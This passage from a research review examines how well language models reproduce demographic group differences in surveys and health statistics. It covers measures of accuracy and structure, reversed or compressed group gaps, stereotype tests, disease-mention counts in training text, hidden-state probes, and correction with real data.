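| Model D, wrong groups | 0.93 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Model E, reversed | 0.87 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

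The first four models have almost the same accuracy but differ on the other measures. The structure score depends on how far apart two groups are and ignores which is higher, so Model E, in the last row, scores 0.95 even though it has the age pattern backwards. A complete reversal is unlikely with hundreds of groups, but a high score should still come with a check on the direction of the most important differences.

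### Results on the World Values Survey

Da Silva and colleagues applied these measures to four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. None of the questions concerns health. The data cover Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States in three rounds between 1995 and 2018. They divided respondents by country, round, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, which gave 687 groups for three questions and 639 for ideology. Each prompt imitated an interview in which the respondent had already given these details.

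The tests covered six open models, versions of them fine-tuned on German or Mexican survey answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) and the older Mixtral 8x7B (2023). Counting each question and elicitation method separately gave 164 combinations, with a median accuracy of 0.832 and a median structure of 0.060. Structure was the lowest of the three parts in 159 of them.

An accuracy of 0.83 is worse than the 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the question, that would come from giving every group the average of the survey's groups. The structure score of 0.06 is low partly because the survey is noisy. The groups average about 39 respondents, so a share measured in one of them can have a standard error of 8 percentage points. Even a perfect model would therefore score below 1, though probably still far above 0.06.

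The models as released, excluding Mixtral, compressed the differences between groups (A below 1) in 43 of 52 combinations, including every one on happiness and ideology. The lowest A was 0.07, so the typical difference between groups had almost vanished. In the other nine combinations, all on religious attendance or trust, the models exaggerated the differences, with A as high as 1.68. But ρ was above 0.1 in only one of those nine, so the exaggerated differences were usually between the wrong groups, and multiplying them all by a constant would not correct the models' answers.

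Newer models did better on some questions. These are combined scores for models as released, based on sampled answers:

| | Happiness | Ideology | Religious attendance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, from an earlier study's data | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (2025) | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (2026) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
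| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 on religious attendance, so its structure score there must be at least 0.38, because the other two parts of the score can't exceed 1. That is more than six times the median. But it scored below GPT-3 on ideology, and a model with only 2 billion parameters scored best on happiness.

Small differences in ρ near zero mean little, but they can change the combined score substantially. If accuracy is 0.8 and adaptability is 0.5, a rise in ρ from 0 to 0.01 lifts the combined score from 0 to 0.16. Da Silva and colleagues warn against using such scores to rank models.

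### Adding a respondent's demographic record

*Necessary for What?*, a study from November 2026, focuses on the direction of differences between groups. Models received eight of a real respondent's survey answers and predicted that person's answer to another question, both with and without the 15 demographic facts the survey recorded, such as age, income and religion.

The study had models predict answers from two surveys of people in the United States. It used 63 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, which had 1,000 respondents, and 27 from a 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) survey on national identity and citizenship, which had 1,513. It tested eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on both surveys, and GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Pew survey only.

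The researchers then compared pairs of groups, such as Black and White respondents, on each question. They kept only the differences of at least 5 percentage points that chance could not easily explain, which left 1,281 in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the ISSP survey. They counted a difference as reproduced if the model's answers met both conditions in the same direction, reversed if they met both in the opposite direction, and missed otherwise.

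Even with the demographic record, the open models missed 55% of the differences. Of the rest, about one in nine pointed the wrong way. The median difference in the models' answers was 21% of the real one, so a 20-point gap in the survey would typically shrink to about 4 points. For three in ten differences, a researcher using the models' answers would conclude that the groups were less than 5 points apart.

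For comparison, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to other respondents' answers to the same question. It missed only 19% of the differences and reversed none. The regression had the advantage of using real answers to each question, but its results show that the inputs contained enough information to predict most of the differences. It also underestimated the differences, with a median size of 0.74 in the Pew survey and 0.55 in the ISSP survey. Some shrinkage is expected, because selecting only clear differences favours those that chance has enlarged.

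Performance varied a great deal between models. These results are for the Pew survey, with the demographic record:

| | Reproduced | Missed | Reversed | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 60.2% | 38.0% | 1.8% | 0.85 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (2026) | 58.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 51.8% | 46.4% | 1.8% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 49.6% | 46.9% | 3.5% | 0.33 |
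| OLMo 3 7B (2025) | 29.7% | 45.1% | 25.2% | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 17.8% | 0% | 0.74 |

The better recent models reversed few differences between groups, and their main error was missing them. Gemma 4 31B's median size was closer to 1 than the regression's, but it missed twice as many differences, so a model with a good median size can still get particular comparisons wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 reproduced 36.2% of the differences and missed 63.0%. The gap between it and the other models may partly reflect the method, because it wrote out its probabilities, while the other models' figures came from next-token probabilities.

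Average error can also fall while the number of reversals rises. Adding the demographic record reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average error in the Pew differences by 1.9 percentage points, but the model reversed 104 more of them.

### Whose profile the model sees

A model could reproduce group differences by giving a typical answer for whatever income or race appears in the prompt, without capturing much about the individuals in each group. To test this, the researchers randomly reassigned the demographic profiles among respondents but left each respondent's eight answers in place. They then grouped the predictions both by the profile in the prompt and by the respondent's real characteristics.

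| Share of differences reproduced by the median open model | Pew | ISSP |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by the profile in the prompt | 36% | 25% |
| Grouped by real characteristics | 12% | 12% |

The predicted differences between groups mostly followed the profile in the prompt. For example, people with incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside retirement accounts than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. The median model's gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped the predictions by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped the same predictions by real income.

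The logistic regression also relied on the profiles, but less heavily. With the same reassigned profiles, it reproduced 27% of the Pew differences and 15% of the ISSP differences when people were grouped by their real characteristics. The language models made little use of people's earlier answers in reproducing group differences. With the correct profiles, the seven models that were also tested without earlier answers reproduced 40% of the Pew differences without them and 42% with eight.

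Checking that synthetic respondents show well-known group differences is a common but weak way to validate them. A model can pass this check using the demographic labels alone, and may still fail on a question where people's views do not follow the pattern their labels suggest.

### Circumstances and attitudes

Labels are more informative about people's circumstances than about their attitudes. The researchers divided the Pew questions into 15 about circumstances, such as debts, savings and money worries, and 48 about attitudes, such as views on the causes of inequality and the duties of government. With the demographic record, the median open model reproduced 76% of the differences between groups in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes.

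The regression also did worse on attitudes than on circumstances, but the drop was much smaller, from 92% to 77%. Even among differences of 20 points or more, the models reproduced only 34% of those in attitudes, compared with 92% of those in circumstances.

Models missed a difference between groups on one question about government and reversed a difference on another. Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to think that the federal government should not make economic inequality a priority, but seven of the eleven open models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility to provide an adequate retirement income, but seven models put atheists above Catholics.

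The likely explanation is that income, age and education largely determine who has savings or a mortgage, while people with the same profile can hold very different views. However, the researchers sorted the questions by their wording and describe this part of the study as exploratory. They got the idea from differences by race, so the result for race is not an independent test of it.

Models might reproduce group differences in health fairly well, because a diagnosis such as diabetes is more like a circumstance than an attitude. This is only a guess, since the circumstances in this study were financial. The simulated depression scores are evidence against it, because they don't reproduce the gap between Black and White adults.

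### Accuracy about groups and the avoidance of stereotypes

A model can have accurate information about group differences and still misuse it. For example, a difference in arrest rates between two groups is a poor reason to suspect one person over another. Developers therefore want models to report statistics correctly without treating individuals as typical of their group.

*Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities with 19 US statistics. These cover money and work (such as unemployment, poverty and home ownership), society (such as voter turnout, crime and health insurance) and health (such as life expectancy, obesity, diabetes, HIV and cancer). For each statistic, the researchers asked which sex or racial group has the highest rate and which the lowest. They left out sex for four statistics and race for one.

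The factual score is the percentage of correct answers. Six language models, all in versions from 2024, had these scores:

| | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.7 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4 | 44.4 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 96.7 | 44.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.4 | 39.8 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 |

Part of the gap between sex and race arises because questions about race have four options instead of two. Huang and colleagues add that organisations define racial groups differently. There were only 36 questions about race, so the 2-point difference between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 amounts to less than one question. The score also depends only on the order of the groups, so a model that put the highest rate at ten times the lowest, when it was actually twice as high, would still get full marks if it ordered the groups correctly.

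The second part of the test described everyday situations involving four invented people, each with a name, age, sex and race. In one, a security guard must judge which of the four is least likely to have been involved in shoplifting. In this part, the models chose a person from the statistically "correct" group little more often than chance. GPT-4o did so 54% of the time for sex and 30% for race. When the prompt first stated which groups had the highest and lowest rates, the models relied on this information more. In the cases that asked for the highest rate, GPT-4o then chose a person of the sex with the highest rate 66% of the time and a person of the race with the highest rate 50% of the time.

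Without that reminder, then, the same models could give statistics about groups and largely ignore them when judging individuals. This sits awkwardly with the proof by Huang and colleagues that accuracy and fairness conflict. They measure fairness partly by normalised entropy, so a model does best when it spreads its answers evenly over the groups. Suppose a question has k options and the model gives the correct one with probability a. The entropy is highest when the remaining probability is split equally among the wrong options, so it cannot exceed

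g(a) = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k.

With four racial groups, the maximum entropy is 1 for a model that is right 25% of the time, 0.90 for one that is right half the time, 0.31 for one that is right 90% of the time, and 0 for one that is always right.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that a fair model answers at random. That is reasonable in the shoplifting case, where the model has no evidence about any of the four people. It makes no sense when the question is which group has the highest rate of diabetes, because a random answer is usually wrong. The proof shows only that a model cannot always be right and also spread its answers evenly on the same question. A model could still be right about groups and even-handed about individuals, since those are separate questions.

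Random answers can also be the wrong standard when a model answers a question about one person. A tired 45-year-old woman who asks about her risk of diabetes needs an answer that takes her age into account. The fairness score also includes a second measure, which compares a model's answers about the highest and lowest groups. A model that answered "male" every time would get full marks for fairness because the two sets of answers would be identical.

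### Bias measured against labour statistics

Different standards of fairness can make different models appear biased. In *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two workers, such as a secretary and a construction worker. For each occupation, they calculated the difference between how often a model chose it for "he" and how often it chose it for "she".

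If 90% of an occupation's workers are women, the score that matches the statistics is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If half are women, it is 0. Scores that match the statistics form a line with a slope of 2 when plotted against the share of women in each occupation. The scores of a model that treats both sexes alike form a line with a slope of 0.

GPT-4o mini had a slope of 2.10, the closest to 2, which made it the least biased model by this standard. By the standard of equal treatment, it was the most biased because it treated the sexes most differently, and Llama 2 7B Chat, with a slope of 0.09, was the least biased. The tuned version of Qwen2 7B was wrong by either standard, since its slope of −0.86 means it tended to link occupations with the sex that is less common in them.

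Ko and colleagues surveyed 58 people and found that they preferred answers fairly close to the labour statistics, with a slope of 1.41. The sample is too small to establish what the public considers fair.

Ko and colleagues also gave models a male or female character and asked which of two occupations suited the character better. The slope of 2 is harder to justify here, because the share of nurses who are women is a different quantity from the share of women who are nurses. If one occupation has 100,000 workers, 90% of them women, and another has 1 million, 30% of them women, then 90,000 women work in the first and 300,000 in the second, so the second is the better guess for a woman. A model that chose between the two at their true frequencies among women and among men would score 0.22 for the first occupation. The measure's target is 0.8, so the model would look biased even though its conditional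 distribution was correct.

### Tasks that name sex or race

Training against stereotypes could make a model less willing to state real group differences. To look for such an effect, Plečko and colleagues compared their benchmark's tasks that name sex or race with the rest. Most of their models did slightly worse on the tasks that name them. But the two sets contain very different kinds of tasks:

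| | One characteristic | Two to five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name sex or race | 32 | 86 | 118 |
| Name neither | 43 | 8 | 51 |

Models scored lower on tasks with several characteristics, which make up 73% of the first set of 118 tasks but only 16% of the second set of 51. Suppose a model scored 41 on every task with one characteristic and 33 on every task with several, the best averages in the benchmark, whether or not the task named sex or race. It would average 35.2 on the first set and 39.7 on the second, a gap of more than 4 points without any effect of safety training.

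Differences in subject matter could push the result the other way. Models did well on the questions about arrests, occupations and degrees, all of which name sex or race. The 51 other tasks include all nine comparisons between states. The comparison cannot separate these influences because the tasks are not matched on subject and number of characteristics.

A better test would compare the same model before and after safety training. If the training suppressed group differences, scores should fall on the 118 tasks and stay about the same on the 51. The closest evidence compares base and instruction-tuned models on the 94 tasks with several characteristics, of which 86 name sex or race. Tuning made little difference, raising some scores and lowering others. This counts against a large effect, but tuning also teaches models to follow instructions, which could have raised scores enough to offset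 a loss.

In Ko and colleagues' pronoun test, tuning moved Llama 2 13B closer to the labour statistics, raising its slope from 0.19 to 0.92, but moved Qwen2 7B further away, lowering its slope from about 0 to −0.86.

### Age, sex, race and income

*Necessary for What?* gives separate results for several characteristics in the Pew survey. These are percentages of the real differences, pooled over the eleven open models:

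| | Circumstances, reproduced | Attitudes, reproduced | Attitudes, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 83% | 42% | 9% |
| Race | 82% | 46% | 2% |
| Education | 84% | 28% | 9% |
| Age | 59% | 23% | 13% |
| Religious affiliation | 58% | 18% | 9% |

The models reproduced differences by income comparatively well, but still tended to make them too small. Across circumstances and attitudes together, their median size was 0.71 of the real one. The models in the depression audit instead made the income gap far too large, so a correction that worked for economic questions could make estimates of health worse.

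The results for race differ between surveys. The Pew figures are among the best in the table, and reversals were rare. In the ISSP survey, which records ethnic origin in more detail, the median size of the differences was 0.01, and almost half of those that the models did not miss were reversed. For example, in six of the eleven models' estimates, people of Mexican origin attached less importance to American ancestry than people of English origin did, but respondents reported the opposite. The two surveys ask about different subjects, so the finer categories may not be the cause of the worse ISSP results.

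Age had the highest rate of reversal on attitudes, which is a concern because many illnesses become more common with age, although the economic questions don't directly test how models handle those health patterns. Da Silva and colleagues also calculated their score within each age group, measuring how well the models distinguished people of similar age by country, employment and other characteristics. The average combined score rose from 0.21 for people aged 25–34 to 0.32 for those aged 75 and over, but the oldest group supplied only 28 of the survey's 687 subdivisions.

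The table omits sex because its two categories allow only one comparison per question, so the 15 questions about circumstances could give at most 15 differences, below the study's minimum of 20. The *Fact-or-Fair* results suggest that models usually identify which sex has the higher rate, but they don't show whether models get the size of the gap right. Da Silva and colleagues found almost equal combined scores within each sex, 0.25 for women and 0.24 for men.

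In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models predict the answers of individual ISSP respondents from more than 30 countries. Most models were right 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing. On questions about citizenship, accuracy was 43.0% for women and 41.9% for men. On questions about social networks and the role of government, it was about 38% for people over 55, higher than for some younger groups.

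Gaps in accuracy between groups are weak evidence about group differences. If 60% of women and 50% of men choose the same popular answer, a model that always gives that answer will be right more often about women, even though it treats the sexes identically. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' training text may describe some groups more clearly than others, but a group whose members mostly give the same answer is also easier to predict.

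Evidence is most limited for small groups and for combinations of characteristics. *Necessary for What?* excluded any group with fewer than 30 answers to a question and compared groups on one characteristic at a time. Its results for race and age therefore do not show how well the models would describe, for example, older Hispanic women. According to the study, errors for such groups may be larger than those it measured.

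## Where the errors come from and what reduces them

Language models learn about populations mainly from text, and people don't write about groups and illnesses in proportion to how common they are. This could explain many of the errors described in earlier sections. Models may also have too little data on combinations of characteristics, or fail to use information they already contain.

### How often texts mention groups and illnesses

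In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial groups and genders in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. They then examined Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on that collection. For each disease, they ranked the groups by the score a model gave to sentences saying that the patients are usually White, usually Black and so on.

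Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they disagree on as many pairs of groups as they agree on. Tau was near 0 between the models' rankings and those based on real disease rates, which were available for only 15 of the diseases. The models' rankings usually agreed better with the counts from The Pile, especially for gender.

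Even so, the counts explained the models' rankings poorly. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all 89 diseases, but in the text Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of them. The models' rankings matched the text no better for the diseases mentioned most often. Larger models also tended to follow the text's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones.

Chen and colleagues found no better agreement with real disease rates in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, where tau never exceeded 0.33 and had a median of −0.05. The language of the prompt was another source of error, as the Llama and Mistral models favoured women when prompted in Chinese and men when prompted in French.

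The results for race are weaker evidence than they look, because the sentences describe which group patients usually belong to, while the survey measures how common an illness is within each group. Suppose an illness affects 15% of Indigenous people and 10% of White people. Indigenous people are about 0.7% of the US population and White people about 58%, so White patients would still outnumber Indigenous patients by more than 50 to 1. A model that scored "usually White" highest would be right about the patients but would be marked wrong. This problem is much smaller for gender, because the numbers of men and women are almost equal, but tau was near 0 there too.

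Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, made a similar count for 18 diseases in RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model. The table covers the mentions of a disease that had a word for race or gender within a 100-word window:

| | Share of mentions | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
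| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Male | 56.4% | 49.1% |
| Female | 43.6% | 50.9% |

Some of the excess for Black people may come from counting "black" where it means the colour. Writers may also leave race out when a patient is White, because they treat White as the default. Only 8% of the disease mentions had a word for race nearby. In The Pile, by contrast, White was the most frequent racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases. The direction of the imbalance therefore depends on which text, diseases and keywords a researcher chooses.

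Hansen and colleagues also compared the text with patient descriptions written by GPT-4. The text over-represented Black patients for every disease except hepatitis B, and GPT-4 often exaggerated this, as with lupus and high blood pressure. For tuberculosis, GPT-4 over-represented Hispanic patients even though the text under-represented them. The model may have linked Hispanic patients to tuberculosis indirectly, for instance through poverty, so counts of words that appear together can't fully predict its errors.

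### Exaggeration of real patterns

Many of these errors exaggerate a real difference. Earlier work found that women are about 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis but 97% of the patients GPT-4 invented with the disease. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) followed up that work in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* and found the same tendency in an open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct (2024). Of the patients it invented, 94% of those with multiple sclerosis and 98% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were female. The real shares are about 76% and 64%.

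The sampling temperature probably explains only a small part of this. If a model had the correct shares and chose the patient's sex with a single token, the temperature of 0.7 that Ahsan and colleagues used would raise a share of 76% to 84% and a share of 64% to 69%.

Ahsan and colleagues traced the model's choice of a patient's sex to its internal calculations as it processes the name of the disease. They replaced some of the values in those calculations with values from the prompt "The patient is Male". This had little effect at normal strength, but at double strength every patient became male. The experiment located the association within the model, but it replaced one extreme with another instead of producing the correct share of each sex.

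Synthetic respondents' answers are also too predictable from their descriptions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that a respondent's description predicted 19% of the variation in real people's answers to a European survey, compared with 70% for Google's Gemini and 73% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The models' answers to 15 questions varied along only about five independent dimensions, while people's varied along almost ten. This fits the exaggerated correlations between weight, income and depression in the simulated NHANES records.

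Answers can depend this strongly on the description even when a model makes groups too similar, because the model can also understate the variation within each group. Suppose two equally large groups average 4 and 6 on a scale, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Group membership then explains 20% of the variation. If a model's groups average 4.5 and 5.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.33 within each group, membership explains about 70%, even though the difference between the averages is half as large.

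### How much data several variables need

Stone's theorem, introduced in the first section, describes how a shortage of data limits accuracy. With d variables and n observations, the error can in general shrink no faster than n^(−1/(2+d)).

The rate follows from a trade-off. To estimate the risk of an illness for one kind of person, a statistician averages over similar people, who differ from that person by at most h in each variable. These people's risks differ from that person's, which adds an error proportional to h. The number of people within that distance is proportional to n·h^d, so the random error is proportional to 1/√(n·h^d). A larger h increases the first error and reduces the second. The two errors balance when h = 1/√(n·h^d), which gives h = n^(−1/(2+d)).

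Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2+d) times as much data:

| Variables | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 3 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 5 | 128 times | 10 million times |

These figures apply to functions that have one derivative but can otherwise take almost any shape. Stone's general formula gives a faster rate for smoother functions. If the function has two derivatives, halving the error for five variables takes about 23 times as much data.

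Survey categories make the problem even easier because they divide people into a finite number of groups. The earlier combination of age, sex, race, education and income gave 3,200 groups. Once a sample has enough people in every group, a researcher can count each group directly, and halving the error takes only four times the data, however many variables define the groups.

Regular patterns reduce the requirement further. If each characteristic multiplies the odds of an illness by the same factor in every group, 25 numbers determine all 3,200 risks. These are one starting level and one number for each category after the first (9 for age, 1 for sex, 4 for race, 3 for education and 7 for income). Allowing every pair of characteristics to interact raises the total to 235. Real populations may be less regular, but the benchmark of Plečko and colleagues also relies on some regularity, because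 its correct answers for combinations of characteristics come from decision trees that share information between similar groups.

The theorem also assumes that the learner is trained on individual observations. A language model's training text also contains published percentages, and one sentence can summarise thousands of interviews, so it is unclear what n would be for a language model. In addition, the benchmark's scores did not clearly fall as the number of characteristics rose from two to five. A shortage of data may cause the errors, but the theorem does not establish that it does.

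### Information missing from the written answers

Before a model produces a token, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers for every token in the prompt. These lists, called hidden states, may contain information that doesn't reach the answer. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), of the Bank of England, tested this in *Revealing economic facts* on 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 EU regions and 1,986 US companies, with 7 to 13 statistics for each group.

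Their main model was Llama 3 8B (2024). They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the figure it wrote. They also fitted a linear model, often called a probe, to predict the true statistic from the 4,096 numbers in one hidden state. For the regional data, they tested the probe only on places outside the states or larger regions used to fit it.

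The table gives the rank correlation with the true figures, where 1 means that the places are in exactly the right order:

| | Written answer | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days late, US counties | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.68 |
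| Life expectancy, EU regions | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Female life expectancy, UK districts | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | −0.43 | 0.62 |

The linear model helped most with statistics that people seldom discuss. For common ones, the language models' written answers were as good or better, and many of the population figures they gave were exactly right. Across US counties and companies, the average gain from the linear model was 0.16 for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

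A few dozen true figures were usually enough for the linear model to beat the written answers, and with 50 labelled examples it did so on nearly all the statistics. It also beat a reasoning model, Qwen's QwQ-32B (2025), on most of them, although QwQ-32B wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for its non-reasoning counterpart.

However, a rank correlation measures only how well the order matches, not whether the figures are accurate. The study also covers named places and companies, which people write about a lot. A group such as low-income Hispanic women aged 45 to 54 has no name, so a model's hidden states may contain much less information about it.

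### What the labelled examples add

A probe can succeed even if the language model doesn't contain the statistic, because the labelled examples also supply information. Suppose a hidden state records only how urban a region is. A linear model trained on fifty true burglary rates would learn that cities have more burglaries, and could then rank other regions fairly well without any information about burglary from the language model.

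*Structured but Silent* (2026) shows how to check for this. It used probes of a model's hidden states to classify the capabilities a request calls for, and compared them with classifiers that used only the text of the request. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time, and the text classifiers were right 83% to 86% of the time. On requests with misleading wording, the probe was right 60% of the time and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. Using the hidden states improved accuracy, but by much less than a reader would assume from the 94% alone.

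Some results from Buckmann and colleagues support the same caution. For most company statistics, a prompt with only the company's name worked as well as one that also named the statistic. The hidden states therefore held general information about the company, and the labelled examples showed how that information related to a statistic such as profits. A network trained on other statistics did not reliably predict a new one.

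Two further tests support the idea that the language model holds information its answers don't use. In the first, the researchers trained the network on true figures for other statistics and on the language model's own rough answers for the new one. The network's estimates were more accurate than those answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points, even though it had no true figures for the new statistic. In the second, adding hidden states to a standard method for filling in missing data cut the average error for US counties by 14% compared with using the other known statistics alone.

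*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) likewise found that hidden states contained correct answers that the models did not choose. Its probes were also trained on labelled answers, so the same caution applies to the size of the gap it reports.

### Training on written life stories

If the information is missing altogether, more training might supply it. Plečko and colleagues tried this with the drug-use survey and the BRFSS telephone survey. For each survey, they drew 2,500 respondents and had Gemma 3 27B write a story of under 200 words about each one, including the person's age, sex, race and survey answers. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to continue such stories, and stopped when the models predicted unseen stories best.

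These were the results when they asked for a probability directly:

| | Drug-use survey | BRFSS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one characteristic | Higher on 6 of 10 tasks | Higher on 4 tasks, down to 0 on 1 |
| Mistral 7B, one characteristic | Higher on 3 of 10 tasks | Higher on 1 task, lower on 3 |
| Llama 3 8B, several characteristics | 0 on all 33 tasks, as before | No task higher |
| Mistral 7B, several characteristics | 0 on all 33 tasks, as before | Down to 0 on every task |

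Plečko and colleagues expected question-answer prompting to benefit more, because the stories show one person's "yes" or "no" at a time. But scores with this prompting improved little on the drug-use survey and inconsistently on BRFSS, where Llama's scores fell sharply on some tasks.

The small number of stories can explain only some of these failures. If 2,500 people are divided evenly into 100 groups of 25, a simple count in each group of an outcome that affects 10% of people would be off by 4.9 points on average and score about 51. With 400 groups of about six people, the same count would score 0. The stories could therefore have supported useful estimates for two or three characteristics, but the models did not produce such estimates.

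The printed instructions for the drug-use stories also mistakenly list alcohol use twice, the second time with the respondent's answer about cigarettes. If the researchers used the instructions as printed, many stories began from contradictory facts about drinking. The mistake can't explain the zeros on marijuana and cocaine.

The experiment covers two small models and one kind of text. Plečko and colleagues avoided training on tables of percentages because they regarded it as teaching facts instead of distributions. That distinction hardly matters to a user who only wants the right number, and such training could work better. The story experiment also does not show whether fine-tuning on survey answers would help, as da Silva and colleagues tried for Germany and Mexico.

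### Web search and memorised questions

Plečko and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 web access on the 11 tasks where it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again. One likely reason, as in the earlier web-search test on NHANES questions, is that agencies seldom publish figures such as marijuana use by education, sex and race.

Web access could also improve an answer without raising its score. In the earlier insurance example, any answer more than 8 points from the true 92% scored 0. If web access moved the model's answer from 62.5% to 82.5%, the error would fall from 29.5 to 9.5 points, but the score would still be 0. Reporting the error in percentage points, along with the pages the model retrieved, would show whether the search failed or helped without changing the score.

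Conversely, models may have scored well because they had memorised the benchmark's questions. Plečko and colleagues tested for this using question entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a question's wording is to the model. Memorised questions should be easy to predict, and so have low entropy, and they should also have high scores. They found no such link between low entropy and high scores for Llama 3 8B or Phi-4.

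This is reasonable evidence that those two models had not memorised the questions word for word, but it doesn't rule out that they learned the answers from published tables. Researchers could test for that by comparing a model's accuracy on statistics published before its training with its accuracy on similar ones published afterwards.

### Correcting estimates with real data

A small number of real observations can correct some errors. Fifty examples were enough for the linear models above, and using known outcomes removed most of the calibration error in the earlier hospital study. Combining a model's prior with a small sample can also help.

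The sample's size limits how accurately it can correct a model's estimates. Suppose a model overestimates the rate of an illness by 5 percentage points in every group. If the true rate is 20%, a random sample of 100 people has a standard error of 4 points, almost as large as the error it should correct. A sample of 400 reduces the standard error to 2 points. But that sample also gives the population average directly, so the model contributes only the differences between groups, which models often estimate poorly.

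Partial pooling is an established statistical method for small groups that needs no language model. It moves each group's figure towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group is small. If 4 of 20 people in a group have an illness and the overall rate is 10%, giving both figures equal weight produces an estimate of 15%. In a preregistered comparison, *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), this method gave better estimates than synthetic respondents. According to the title, the advantage didn't extend to synthetic answers used as covariates, which are inputs to a statistical model of real data.

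Official totals can also serve as the real data. Buckmann and colleagues fitted their linear model to US state figures and used it to estimate county figures. On most statistics, these estimates were more accurate than the written answers. They were also more accurate than simply giving each county its state's figure, though in Germany the corresponding rule did well on many statistics. The method failed badly at estimating population with the Llama models.

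### Computing statistics from microdata

A model that can run code doesn't need to have learned the statistic, because it can select the right respondents from the survey's microdata and calculate the share. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, tested this with American Community Survey microdata on 35 tasks, including weighted population estimates and estimates of cause and effect.

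The models got 75% to 92% of the descriptive tasks right when they had code and data. Without these, their errors were often large enough to change a decision, which suggests that the models with code and data were not simply recalling the answers. Poorly labelled variables and unclear documentation lowered accuracy for all the models.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *LongDA*, with 505 questions from 30 official publications on 17 US surveys, including NHANES and the drug-use survey. The models received the raw data and the documentation, which averaged 263,500 tokens, but not the publications. They had to find the right variables, population and survey weights themselves. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% or 1 unit of the published figure, whichever margin was larger.

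| | Usable answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 91% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 67% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 70% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 49% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 47% | 12% |

Both percentages are shares of all 505 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 79% of its usable answers and GPT-5 in 76%, so much of the gap between them came from DeepSeek failing to answer in the required form.

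The main difficulty was finding information in the documentation. When Li and colleagues removed the tool for searching documents by keyword, GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 69% to 58%. More reasoning brought no clear benefit. Models did comparatively well on the drug-use survey despite its long documentation, probably because its public files include many ready-made variables. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

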